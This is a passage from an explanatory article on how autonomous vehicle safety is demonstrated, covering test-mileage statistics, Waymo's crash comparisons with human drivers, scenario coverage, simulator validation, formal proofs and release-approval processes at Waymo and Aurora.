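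θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−Rn)]

Setting this equal to C and solving for n gives:

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (R − ε)

With R at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε at a tenth of that and C at 95%, the distances are:

| Confidence before the test (θ) | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 70% | 214 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

Strong prior evidence saves a lot of driving. When the prior evidence is weak, the method requires slightly more driving than the ordinary formula, because it assumes the worst about everything the engineers did not specify. The last row needs no miles because the engineers were already as confident as the test requires.

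The reduction in test miles is justified only if the 90% is. That figure has to come from evidence other than the test miles, such as design analysis, simulation or the record of a similar system, and there is no agreed way to convert such evidence into a percentage. A team that writes 90% when its evidence supports only 70% cuts the test from 214 million miles to 76 million without making the car any safer.

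If a death occurs, the least favourable prior puts the 90% probability at a rate so close to zero that the death practically rules it out, and no amount of driving can restore confidence. To avoid this, the engineers must also state the lowest death rate that any real car could achieve. If they put it at a thousandth of the human rate, one death raises the required driving from 76 million miles to about 700 million.

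### Other ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways to reduce the driving needed to check residual risk. They started from an example in ISO 21448, the standard for harm that occurs when nothing has broken. In it, an automatic emergency braking system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

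The simplest option is to ask for less confidence. The example in ISO 21448 uses 67%, and by the zero-event formula a 95% test has to be 2.7 times as long. Betschinske and colleagues object that lowering the figure without a good reason could look like negligence. Most of the other methods try to get more information from each mile:

| Method | How it saves driving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
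| Count dangerous behaviour rather than harm | If one needless stop in 100 causes a collision, the limit for stops can be 100 times the limit for collisions | The "one in 100" needs its own evidence |
| Test backup sensors separately | Two independent sensors that each miss one person in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million | The same fog may defeat both |
| Drive the most difficult routes | The vehicle meets more danger per mile | Nobody has shown how to convert the results back to ordinary driving |
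| Extrapolate from near misses | Near misses are far more common than crashes | The answer depends on how engineers measure "near" |
| Replay old recordings through new software | Engineers reuse the same miles | New sensors would have recorded something different |

Another method, sequential testing, lets engineers check results as they arrive and stop when the answer is clear. It helps most after an event, because the team can continue under rules it set in advance instead of starting again. It rarely shortens a test with no events. At 99% confidence, finishing in less than the zero-event distance would require a test that rejected more than 92% of vehicles with the better performance it was designed to detect.

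Betschinske and colleagues found serious gaps or a lack of practical guidance in all ten methods, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Their ratings are their own judgements, but some gaps are clear. For instance, the method for difficult routes still lacks the correction needed for an unbiased estimate.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo now has enough driverless miles to compare many kinds of crash directly with human driving, but not deaths. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the main peer-reviewed analysis, covers 56.7 million of these miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its headline results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than with human drivers.

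Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences. The intervals assume that the counts follow a Poisson distribution and that the figures for human drivers are exact.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
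| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

These crashes include those that other people caused. The intervals allow only for chance, and the more serious objections concern the human column.

Waymo builds that column from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This matching matters because human crash rates vary widely by location. On this measure, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Its reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) mainly because the human rates differ. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time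 of day, although people crash more often late at night.

A comparison can also mislead if it counts crashes for one group and crashed vehicles for the other. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with 3.3. Compared with 1.9, a fleet that drove exactly like the public would look more than 70% worse.

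Under-reporting of human drivers' crashes biases the comparison against Waymo. Federal rules require driverless operators to report even minor crashes, while the national road safety regulator estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. The correction uses a national estimate that may be wrong for particular cities, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

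*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used a different method and found a smaller, though still large, difference. The researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be between about 59% and 75%, and the judgements about which crashes people would report add further uncertainty.

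The IIHS summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also gives results by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. These figures include crashes that only damaged property, so San Francisco's 35% does not contradict Waymo's 90%. For injury crashes in all four cities together, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

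Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, although critics sometimes suspect that driverless cars cause such crashes by braking abruptly. Waymo's cars also ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

Another objection is that the average driver sets a low bar, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Nobody has good mileage figures for sober drivers, but insurance records allow a comparison with newer cars. Waymo reports that a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 90% fewer injury claims than for recent human-driven models and 92% fewer than for all human-driven cars. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the gap. Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless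 Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as a benchmark, but Waymo had only about one million driverless miles to compare at the time.

Driverless taxis also spend much of their time empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury when they crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined reports from all American operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless vehicles, the figure rose to 44%, so empty vehicles explained about 42% of the gap. This weakens comparisons based on injuries, but it does not explain Waymo's airbag result. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that reduction is also 82%.

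Jang found that tow-aways are an unreliable measure of crash severity. Tow trucks removed only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes and the other party's vehicle in 159. Companies tow any automated car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight, so counting tows makes driverless crashes look more severe than they are.

These studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. They do not show whether the same is true of deaths, and Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, a national benchmark and a single system that does not change.

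### When do miles on old software count for new software?

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many software and hardware versions. The company pools them because dividing the data would leave too few crashes in each part and because most of the miles are recent. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but it reveals little about the latest release. Suppose a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and ran for 5 million miles. It would add about three crashes to a total of 183, barely changing the overall figure. Waymo therefore makes its release decisions separately, using predicted collision rates among other criteria, as Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*.

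A company with a large fleet can recheck some outcomes for each software version. Against Waymo's human benchmarks, the zero-event formula requires 0.8 million miles without an injury crash, or 14 million without a serious-injury crash. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could cover the first distance within days and the second within weeks or a few months. The 250 million miles required for deaths would take over a year even at 4 million a week, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software by then. These checks also happen after release, when the public is already exposed to any new fault.

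Distance driven with old software is more useful for learning about the road than about the new software. ISO 21448 allows engineers to split the rate of a dangerous failure into how often a triggering situation occurs and how often the system then fails, and to measure the two in different tests. As an illustration, suppose the hospital shuttle drove 20,000 km with its old software and met 40 people who stepped out close in front of it. With 95% confidence, this happens no more than once per 384 km. The new software then handles 3,000 realistic staged encounters without a failure, so with 95% confidence it fails in no more than one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one failure per 384,000 km, with at least 90% confidence because the two 5% chances of error add up to at most 10%. To show the same thing by driving alone, the new version would need to cover nearly 900,000 km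 without a failure.

This works only if the new software does not change how often people step out in front of the shuttle. A version that drives closer to parked ambulances would encounter more people at short range, so the old count would be too low. Betschinske and colleagues note that this problem is greater for systems that drive continuously, because their behaviour affects which situations they encounter.

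Developers may also want to carry over the old version's good record as a whole, which requires showing that the new version is no worse. If they are 95% confident that the old version met the limit and 90% confident that the new one is at least as safe, they can be sure of only 85% confidence that the new one meets the limit, since either belief could be wrong. Another billion miles on the old version could raise the first figure to nearly 100%, but they still couldn't be sure of more than 90% for the new one. At that point, they would learn more by examining what they changed. A corrected street name on the map might justify near-certainty that the new version is no worse, whereas a retrained pedestrian detector would need new tests.

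## What can scenario tests, simulation and formal proof show before deployment?

A newly retrained pedestrian detector has no driving record, so its developers need other evidence before it is used in a vehicle carrying passengers. They can stage dangerous situations on a test track or simulate them on a computer instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. For some parts of the software, they can also prove mathematically that a particular fault cannot occur. All hospital shuttle numbers in this section are illustrative.

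### From operating conditions to test results

A scenario describes a traffic situation and how it develops, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked ambulance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains how to test a vehicle with scenarios, following a method that a United Nations working party is developing. Developers describe the operational design domain (ODD) and search databases for scenarios that can occur in it. The databases draw on accident records, recordings of everyday driving and expert knowledge. Developers then turn the scenarios into tests, divide the tests among simulation, track and public road, and compare the results with pass criteria.

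A scenario usually starts as a sentence and becomes more precise. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels of detail, which it traces to the PEGASUS research project:

| Level | Shuttle example (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Functional (plain words) | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked ambulance |
| Abstract (conditions a computer can check) | The ambulance hides the pedestrian until they enter the shuttle's lane |
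| Logical (ranges of values) | Shuttle at 5–20 km/h; pedestrian at 0.5–2 m/s, appearing 3–20 m ahead |
| Concrete (one value for each quantity) | Shuttle at 10 km/h; pedestrian at 1.2 m/s, appearing 5 m ahead |

Engineers can run only concrete scenarios, and their number grows quickly. Ten values for each of the three quantities give 1,000 tests. Adding ten levels each of daylight, rain and clothing brightness gives a million. Engineers therefore test a sample, often concentrating on values where the vehicle only just passes or fails.

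The pass criterion matters as much as the choice of scenario. If the shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h when a pedestrian appears 5 m ahead, it brakes after half a second and still hits them at about 15 km/h. At 10 km/h it stops in 2.7 m. Both runs would pass a criterion of "brakes within half a second", but the faster run would fail "does not hit the pedestrian", showing that the shuttle approaches parked ambulances too fast. However, no useful vehicle could avoid someone who steps out half a metre ahead. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping deals with this by forbidding only collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so someone has to work out what a competent driver could have prevented.

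A plain count of passes treats every test as equally important. To estimate risk, Op den Camp and de Gelder multiply how often each scenario occurs by the chance of a crash and the severity of its consequences, then add up the results:

| Scenario (illustrative) | Encounters per 10 million km | Chance of a collision | Chance that a collision causes serious injury | Serious injuries per 10 million km |
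|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steps out close in front | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 0.1 |
| Someone has fallen in the lane | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |

Falls are 400 times rarer but contribute five times as much risk. The total is 0.6 serious injuries per 10 million km, below the shuttle's limit of one. If people fall in the lane four times as often as the developers think, the total rises to 2.1, which is over the limit, even though the test results are the same.

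The factors can also depend on one another. People fall more often on wet ground, and rain may make them harder for a camera to see. Multiplying the average frequency of falls by the camera's average performance would then underestimate the risk. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 requires engineers to account for such links if they use a scenario's rarity to argue that its risk is low.

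ISO 21448 also calls for statistical evidence that unidentified scenarios pose a low risk. One useful tool is Good–Turing estimation, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies to machine learning in general. Suppose the shuttle's developers classify 2,000 recorded encounters with people and find 12 kinds that occur exactly once. Dividing 12 by 2,000 gives an estimated 0.6% chance that the next encounter will be of a kind they have never recorded. At 100 encounters a day, a new kind would appear roughly every other day.

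This estimate depends on how finely the developers classify encounters. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) found that finer categories require more data before a collection can count as complete, while coarser ones risk grouping together scenarios that differ. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the missing kinds of encounter are. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the dangers include many very rare events, finding enough of them before launch may be too expensive.

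### Why 100% coverage can miss a danger

Coverage is the degree to which a set of scenarios represents the ODD. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, express it as a percentage. They sort scenarios into categories, such as "crosses the lane", and attach tags, such as "child". They then choose how many examples they want, n, for each pairing of a category with a tag. If N is the number they have found for a pairing, then:

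coverage = (sum of the smaller of n and N, over all pairings) / (n × number of categories × number of tags)

Suppose the shuttle's developers want ten examples of each pairing and have these:

| Category (illustrative) | Adult | Child | Wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the lane | 50 | 12 | 10 |
| Emerges from behind a vehicle | 20 | 10 | 4 |

Five of the pairings contribute 10 each and the last contributes 4, so coverage is 54 out of 60, or 90%. The 40 surplus cases of adults crossing the lane don't raise coverage. Six more cases of wheelchair users emerging from behind vehicles would bring it to 100%.

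The shuttle might still never have encountered a wheelchair user in low sun, because the table does not record light. Adding a "low sun" tag would not be enough, since every low-sun example could involve an adult. *WM-Cov* (2026) counts pairs of conditions as well as single ones. With three kinds of person, high or low sun, a wet or dry road, and an ambulance present or absent, there are 24 combinations. Three tests can include every condition, and six can include every pair. Those six tests would leave 18 combinations untested, possibly including a wheelchair user behind an ambulance in low sun on a wet road.

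Running all 24 would cover the list, but the campus contains things not on it. For example, a porter may walk backwards across the lane, pulling a bed that hides most of their body. De Gelder and colleagues also distinguish the ODD from the conditions a system meets in service. The shuttle's ODD excludes thick fog, so a list based on the ODD would omit it, but fog can still arrive when the shuttle is halfway round the route.

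De Gelder and colleagues tested their coverage measures on more than 200,000 scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways. With ten categories and 18 tags, they reached 100% coverage when they required ten examples of each pairing. But about a quarter of the recorded time fell into none of the ten categories. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would fill that gap. Replacing all ten with a single category, "driving on a motorway", would also fill it, but would provide almost no information. The recordings also track only cars and trucks, so even perfect coverage of them would provide no evidence about pedestrians on the carriageway.

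A set of tests can also contain the right conditions in the wrong proportions. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares the mix of conditions in a test set with an estimate of the mix in service, allowing for uncertainty in that estimate. If half the shuttle's tests involve children, who make up 3% of the people on campus, the tests are good for finding failures around children. But the overall failure rate in those tests would not predict the rate in service unless the developers reweighted the results.

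Developers have no accepted coverage percentage at which to stop testing. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reported no established method for deciding when scenarios are comprehensive or realistic enough. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) found it hard to set coverage targets. A safety case is therefore more informative if developers state in it what they counted and left out, as well as the percentage.

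### When can engineers trust a simulator?

To support the risk table's "1 in 10,000" chance of a collision with 95% confidence, the developers need about 30,000 collision-free tests. That many tests are practical only in simulation, where mistakes also hurt nobody. But a simulator can give false confidence by failing to expose a real fault, or raise false alarms by producing failures that would not happen on the road (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, 2026).

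Realistic images are not enough to prevent either error, because a simulated street can look convincing while the simulated car's brakes grip too well. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. They conclude that a closer match in one respect does not show that simulated and physical tests would lead to the same verdict.

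Engineers can check whether a simulator matches reality by running the same software through the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track. Ideally they decide beforehand how much disagreement they will accept, and rely on the simulator only for the kinds of scenario they have compared. They can also check parts of the simulator separately, for example by comparing simulated braking with measured stopping distances.

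Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, published an unusually detailed comparison. They built a digital copy of part of a Californian test track, where a car running the Apollo driving software turned right as a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team then repeated seven cases on the track with a dummy:

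| Verdict in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was good at finding cases worth trying on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. This saved a lot of work, because eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs. The results give much weaker support for trusting a simulated pass, because one of the 15 runs that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track. In that run the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. Even if those runs were independent, the true proportion of simulated passes that are unsafe on the track could be as high as 28%, with 95% confidence.

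Some of the disagreement between the simulation and the track tests came from the track equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand. Fremont and colleagues therefore fed the timings from several track runs back into the simulator. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a simulated vehicle with a real one in manoeuvres such as a rapid reversal of direction, and found an error that neither kind of test would have revealed alone. A vehicle that accelerates harder sideways should also roll more, so the simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were physically inconsistent.

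How much such errors matter depends on the claim. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) compared road data with results from a platform that mixes virtual and physical testing, and found broadly similar traffic movements but stronger oscillations on the platform. A similar discrepancy might not affect whether the shuttle stops before a pedestrian, but it could strongly affect whether standing passengers fall.

Engineers can also compare simulators with one another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test in three simulators and treats a failure as a real fault only if it occurs in all three. This reduces false alarms, but it can discard a real fault that only the most accurate simulator reproduces. It also misses a fault when all three wrongly show a pass.

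### Waymo's tests against a modelled attentive driver

Waymo used simulated scenarios on a large scale before it began driverless taxi rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tested its software in simulated emergencies caused by someone else, such as a driver running a red light. The pass criterion compared the software with a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is always watching the danger.

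No human driver always meets that standard. The model takes its response times from data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road. It tries braking, swerving left and swerving right before using whichever works best, while a person would have to choose without knowing the outcome. In simulated reconstructions of fatal collisions, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver who was responding to someone else's mistake.

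The test set contained over 13,000 scenarios, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Most came from sensor recordings that Waymo made on a closed track, where staff acted out conflicts at safe distances. Engineers could then change the speeds or positions in simulation to make a collision more likely. They used fully artificial scenes for situations that were too dangerous or impractical to stage.

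Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, its software had to cause no more collisions than the model, and no more collisions likely to injure someone seriously. This prevented good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists. The model responded faster in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which made those groups harder to pass. To check that each group could separate good driving from bad, engineers varied the model's response time and added scenarios to any group where its collision rate barely changed.

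Waymo's software passed the scenario tests, but Kusano and colleagues do not report the collision counts, so readers cannot tell by what margin. The result also does not give a crash rate, because Waymo did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. The tests excluded sensor failures and other faults, which Waymo assessed separately.

To check the simulator, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track, using the same software. It required at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track, so that any simulator error would tend to make the software look worse than it was. The track tests used soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, which had to be safe for the car to hit. The checks therefore provide less support for the 52% of scenarios that involved other vehicles.

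Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions, which showed what might have happened if test drivers had not taken over during road trials. Its scenario list had no equivalent for 106 of them (25%). In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not included. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the review had exposed a sizeable gap in coverage even though the list drew on crash databases and more than ten years of road testing.

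Waymo has since reported a low rate of injury crashes, which is consistent with the result of the 2022 tests. This does not show how well the tests predict safety, because the software has changed many times and Waymo also relied on other checks.

### What a proof establishes

Even 13,000 scenarios are a sample. A formal proof can cover every case, provided that engineers can describe the system precisely enough in mathematics.

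In model checking, a computer explores every state that a model of the system can reach and tests whether a property holds in each one. For the shuttle, the property might be that it never moves with a door open. The model checker might find that if a passenger presses the door button just after the software has checked the doors, the shuttle sets off as the door opens. Road tests could easily miss an error that depends on such precise timing. In theorem proving, a computer checks a logical derivation of the property from the definitions in the model. This can cover infinitely many cases, such as every possible speed, but finding the derivation may require expert help.

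*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) shows how such results can support a safety case. The paper uses RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software in which every diagram has an exact mathematical meaning. In one example, a robot carries mail between eight offices and may fail to deliver it if its battery runs out. The battery starts with 20 units of charge, each move uses one unit, and the charging station restores four at a time.

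| Step | Mail robot |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The chance of running out of power at each office is below 0.5 |
| Translation | For every office x from 1 to 8, P(the robot eventually has position x and charge 0) < 0.5 |
| Tool | PRISM, a model checker that can calculate probabilities |
| Result | True for all eight offices, in a model with 643,972 states |
| Place in the argument | Supports the claim that model checking has verified the requirement, which in turn supports the claim that the robot delivers the mail |

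An engineer enters the requirement into a template, which typically takes five to ten minutes. Software then writes the formal property, translates the RoboChart diagram for PRISM and attaches the result to the right claim. PRISM took about 40 seconds per office. Some of the requirements had formal versions written by hand in earlier work, and Yan and colleagues confirmed that the software's versions gave the same verdicts.

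The proof is exact, but it proves a weak requirement. A robot with a 12% chance of running out of power at each of the eight offices would satisfy it, yet would be stranded somewhere 96% of the time. The example also requires that the robot make more than eight moves on average before its battery runs out, and that at least one possible path keep it from getting stuck, but a robot could meet all three requirements and still usually fail to deliver the mail. The example is meant to demonstrate the method, but the same mistake could occur in a real safety case, where a reader might be too impressed by the proof to question the requirement.

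The result also depends on the model's accuracy. A real robot may use more than one unit per move as its battery ages or when it carries a heavy parcel. Yan and colleagues assume the models and requirements are valid, and took most of them from previously validated examples.

Another example uses theorem proving because the model contains real-valued quantities that the usual model checker could not handle directly. The proof shows that an underwater vehicle's safety monitor can never deadlock, meaning it can never reach a state from which it cannot continue. This matters because a frozen monitor could not prevent a collision. But a monitor that keeps running can still make the wrong decision, so the safety case needs separate evidence that the monitor steers the vehicle away from underwater structures.

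The models in the study were all small, with 5 to 25 states in their diagrams. Larger systems can make model checking impractical, and a learned pedestrian detector has no complete specification to check it against. The shuttle's developers could instead prove that the software always commands the brakes after the detector reports a person in five frames, and test how reliably the detector makes those reports.

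### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Evidence | Claim it can support (illustrative) | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Track tests | At 10 km/h, the shuttle stops for a dummy that appears 5 m ahead | Evidence that it responds to real people in the same way |
| Simulation | The shuttle avoids a collision in at least 9,999 of 10,000 variations of that scenario | Agreement with track tests, and evidence that the variations resemble events on campus |
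| Comparison with a modelled driver | In each group of scenarios, the shuttle has no more collisions than an attentive driver would | Evidence that the model represents such a driver |
| Formal proof | The software never commands the shuttle to move while a sensor reports an open door | Evidence that the sensor works and the installed software matches the model |
| Recorded driving | People step out close in front of the shuttle no more than once per 384 km | Evidence that new software does not change how often this happens |

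None of these alone supports the claim that the shuttle will seriously injure fewer than one person per 10 million km. To estimate that rate, the developers have to combine how often each scenario occurs with the simulated chance of a collision and the likely injuries, so an error in any of the three affects the estimate. Another 30,000 simulated runs would make the collision estimate more precise, but would not correct a brake model that stops the shuttle in a metre less than it really needs.

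## How do developers decide that a release is ready?

A release candidate is a fixed combination of software, hardware and settings that a company proposes to deploy. Someone has to weigh all this evidence and decide whether the candidate may go into service. Two American companies, Waymo and Aurora, have described how they decide. Waymo judges each candidate against twelve criteria. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, divided its safety case into claims and launched only after its staff had accepted the evidence for every claim.

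### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo published the criteria in 2025. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them before it releases safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas or introduces new vehicle platforms.

| Subject | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed how the vehicle and its operation could cause harm, and have added protections |
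| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could break in, and how much harm could follow |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks, and the risk from any that has not |
| Crashes | Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start, compared with a benchmark such as the NIEON model of an attentive driver |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
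| | High-severity assessment | Behaviour in scenarios that could badly injure someone |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Conduct in traffic | Rules of the road | How reliably the vehicle obeys traffic law |
| | Impeded progress | How often it stops, slows down or gets stuck where it should not |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | Each software bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
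| | Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour, and whether staff resolve them on time |
| | Field safety | Problems that appear in service, and whether to suspend all or part of it |

Waymo predicts a release's collision rate from collisions and near misses in testing and past service, combined with simulations of how events could have turned out. It compares the prediction with those for earlier releases and tries to trace any change to specific engineering work. An unexplained improvement is less reassuring because it might come from a change in the simulator.

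Impeded progress is on the list because a stationary car can be dangerous. Waymo sets target rates for improper stops near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, and cars that staff have to recover from the road. The high-severity assessment includes how often engineers still discover new kinds of dangerous scenario. If they often find new kinds, many more probably remain untested.

Several of Waymo's criteria cover the company's work as well as the vehicle's driving. For example, the system safety criterion includes the percentage of planned analyses that engineers have finished. A low percentage would mean that Waymo had not yet looked for some of the ways the car could fail, though finishing every analysis would not show that the car drives well.

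### Why Waymo does not add them into one score

The twelve results do not share a unit, so developers cannot simply add them into a single score that would make releases easy to compare. Predicted collisions are given as a rate per million miles. A cybersecurity assessment covers whether an attack is possible and how bad it would be, but an attack that has never happened has no observed frequency. Favarò and colleagues say that a fully numerical total of risks from such different sources "is not currently achievable".

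The criteria also overlap. If a taxi stalls near a fast road and another vehicle hits it, the event counts towards both impeded progress and collision risk. If the other vehicle is a motorcycle, the event also counts towards the risk to vulnerable road users. Adding the results would count the same danger several times.

Waymo instead compares the result for each of its twelve criteria with a separate target, and senior staff then judge all the results together. No criterion formally outranks the others, and Favarò and colleagues say that one failing indicator is rarely enough to show that the risk is unreasonable. But single events have blocked entire deployments or led Waymo to restrict active ones.

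This approach avoids false precision, but the main danger of a total score remains, because good results in one area can still hide bad results in another. When people in a meeting let good results offset bad ones, it is harder to see because there is no formula to inspect. The decision depends heavily on who takes part and whether they set the targets before they saw the results.

### Who approves a release, and with what limits

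Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation begins. A technical expert owns each method and proposes targets for it. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial leaders turns the proposals into guidance for the planned release, and a safety board approves or changes that guidance.

The results then go through the same three levels. Suppose a release candidate is meant to let the taxis drive in denser fog. Each owner writes a report on the candidate, presents it and answers questions. The steering committee considers all the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the safety board decides. Separate reviews check whether the company can support the new service and respond to incidents.

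Besides accepting or rejecting the candidate, the board can restrict its use. If the owners' reports are good except for the results in dense fog, the board can approve the software and leave dense fog out of the operational design domain (ODD). It also decides how quickly the release spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how to divide those miles between cities. The division between cities matters because some conditions within the same ODD are more common in one city than another. If two cities both have rain within the permitted range but one has far more of it, any weakness in the software's handling of rain will cause more harm there.

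A mileage limit reduces exposure. Suppose a company expects a new release to cause one serious injury per 20 million miles but cannot rule out one per 2 million. At the worse rate, the fleet would cause an average of five serious injuries if it drove 10 million miles before the next review, but 0.25 if it drove 500,000. The limit reduces the expected harm if the company's prediction is wrong, but a pedestrian who meets one of the cars is in just as much danger with or without it. It cannot justify releasing software that the company already believes is too dangerous. Excluding dense fog, by contrast, lowers the average risk per mile because it removes some of the most dangerous miles.

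Everyone in this process works for Waymo. The people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the methods, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias. These arrangements should catch some honest mistakes, but the reviewers still depend on a company with a commercial interest in launching.

### What can outsiders check?

Favarò and colleagues do not disclose their numerical targets. For example, their high-severity criterion gives priority to groups of scenarios whose frequency exceeds "X%", with no number given. They argue that industry and regulators need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first agree on which measures to use.

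Outsiders can still look for topics missing from the list and object to the methods. They can also compare Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers, as several studies have done. But they cannot check whether a particular release met its targets or whether those targets were strict. They also cannot properly test Waymo's predictions. If the company published a predicted injury rate before each release, anyone could later compare it with the crash reports to see whether the predictions tend to be too optimistic.

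Even when Waymo has explained a target, it is hard to know whether it still applies. In Waymo's published tests from 2022, its software had to do at least as well as the modelled attentive driver in every group of scenarios. The 2025 criteria include minimum passing scores that vary between groups, but the scores aren't given, so they may be stricter than the old rule for some groups and looser for others.

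### Aurora's claims and its readiness measure

Waymo argues in its safety case that its release procedure is sound, so any release that passes it will be acceptably safe. In the safety case for its first driverless service, Aurora argued more directly that its trucks were acceptably safe on one route, between Dallas and Houston.

Aurora had made its general framework public by August 2021, when Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021) reported on it. The framework is a structure of claims that the company adapts to each vehicle and use. The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims beneath it are that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe and resilient, and that the company is trustworthy and continuously improving.

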